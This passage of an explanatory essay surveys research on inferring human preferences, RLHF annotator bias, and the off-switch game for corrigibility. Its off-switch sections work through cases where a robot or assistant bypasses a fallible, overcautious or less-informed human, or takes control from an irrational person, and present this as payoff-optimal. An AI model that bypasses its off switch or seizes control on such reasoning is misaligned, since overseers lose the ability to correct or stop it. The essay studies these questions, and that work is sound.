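The gains disappear if the system has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had it model people with other biases as Boltzmann choosers, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off, and the system then infers that she values the small one nearly as much as the larger one. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the Boltzmann model.

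In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that a tiny, deliberately designed bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model is worthwhile even though it will never be perfect.

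The system can also be wrong about which options the person had, a problem studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If the grower buys a cheap spray because the shop has run out of the one she prefers, a system without that information will infer that she prefers the cheap one.

A person may also still be learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that infers such a person's preferences by watching them. In one version, the learner's average regret falls to zero, and in another, the learner gradually approaches the best Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods in these settings and proves that other guarantees are impossible.

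Annotators in RLHF also make mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) estimates how rational an annotator was in each comparison and gives less weight to the less reliable comparisons. This is a good remedy for random errors, but it only slows the effect of a consistent bias. If the assistant gave each of the would-be runner's evenings a fifth of the weight, it would reach the same wrong conclusion after 25 evenings instead of five.

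Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators' answers don't express a genuine preference, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or make up a preference on the spot. In two data sets, they found that inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the results depend on whose answers developers include. But the remaining annotators aren't necessarily right, since someone can make the same mistake consistently.

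### The off-switch game

A system that is unsure what people want could let them correct it. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it is certain of its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three choices:

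- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- tell the human what it plans to do and wait, so that she can allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the robot would get from its other choices. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the robot benefits from what the human knows about U.

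Now suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever value the action has, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 10 × e = 8 − 10e.

This is more than 6 only if e is below 0.2.

| Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Probability that the action is bad, if she stops it |
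|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 7 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 5 | 37% |

The last column shows why there is a limit. If the human errs more than 20% of the time, the robot expects her to be wrong more often than right when she reaches for the switch.

### What uncertainty can't do

If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, the same calculation shows that it should wait only if e is below 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. So uncertainty makes a robot defer to a perfectly rational human, but whether it defers to a fallible one also depends on how uncertain it is. A robot that is 80% sure the action is good will defer to a human who errs 10% of the time, but will bypass her if it becomes 95% sure. A robot that is certain will bypass a human who has any chance of error. *The AI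 off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with a boundedly rational human, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone.

The kind of mistake the human makes also matters. Suppose she wrongly stops a good action with probability s and wrongly allows a bad one with probability w. In the example, the robot then gains 2(1 − w) − 8s by waiting instead of acting at once. It never has a reason to bypass a human who approves everything, but it does have a reason to bypass an overcautious one who stops more than a quarter of good actions, even if she also stops every bad one.

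Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as a Boltzmann chooser, who errs less when more is at stake. Someone who errs 20% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 47% of the time when they are 1, so a robot might consult her about large decisions and ignore her about small ones. But some people make serious mistakes about important matters too. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

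Designers could make the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but this can lower its average payoff. If the human errs 30% of the time and the robot wrongly thinks the action is equally likely to be good or bad, it will wait and get 5 on average instead of the 6 it would get by acting at once. Consulting the human can also lower the payoff by taking up her time. If this reduces the payoff by more than 2, the robot in the example should act at once even if she never errs.

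The robot also has to estimate the human's error rate, which raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. When she stops an action, the robot can't tell from her behaviour whether the action was bad or she made a mistake. If its model of her is wrong, it could treat a correct decision as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a robot whose only goal was to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from that person.

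### When the human sees less than the machine

Even a perfectly rational human may lack relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

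| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human should agree only if she has version 2, and they get 1 on average. They get 1.75 on average if the assistant asks only about version 2 code and runs version 1 code without asking, which loses 1 at worst. They therefore do better when the assistant sometimes bypasses the human, even though she is rational and they both want the same thing.

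If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would get 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving her more information or allowing limited communication, can sometimes make the assistant defer less in the best joint strategy. The assistant bypasses her for her own benefit, not because it has a different goal. Even so, she can't judge how well a machine serves her by how readily it lets her switch it off.

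Some researchers therefore don't want to rely on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the system separate utilities for goals such as being truthful and avoiding irreversible actions, and proves that a small set of them is enough for the system to accept correction in an adapted version of this game. The proof assumes that developers can build a system that has these utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a robot assists a human. It requires, among other things, that the robot neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. Under non-Archimedean utilities, which the continuity axiom rules out, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

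### Values that don't form a utility function

All these models assume that the human has a utility function, even if she follows it badly. Tan and colleagues argue that this is at best an approximation. They imagine someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no common scale for comparing the two, and so have a preferential gap.

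This matters for the off-switch game, where the robot infers the sign of U from the human's decision. If she can't rank the robot's action against doing nothing, U has no definite sign, and stopping the action is neither correct nor a mistake. The robot may then treat an arbitrary decision as evidence of what she wants.

Tan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty, and do so differently in different situations. In their model of a decision, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then chooses. A system that learned only her final choices, and not her reasons for them, could easily go wrong in a new situation. They accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off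 against each other.

For broader systems, they propose giving up the aim of satisfying preferences. An AI assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to negotiate and agree on. Developers would no longer need to find a single utility function for each user, but they would still have to learn what a good assistant does from people's judgements, which can also be inconsistent, hasty or biased.
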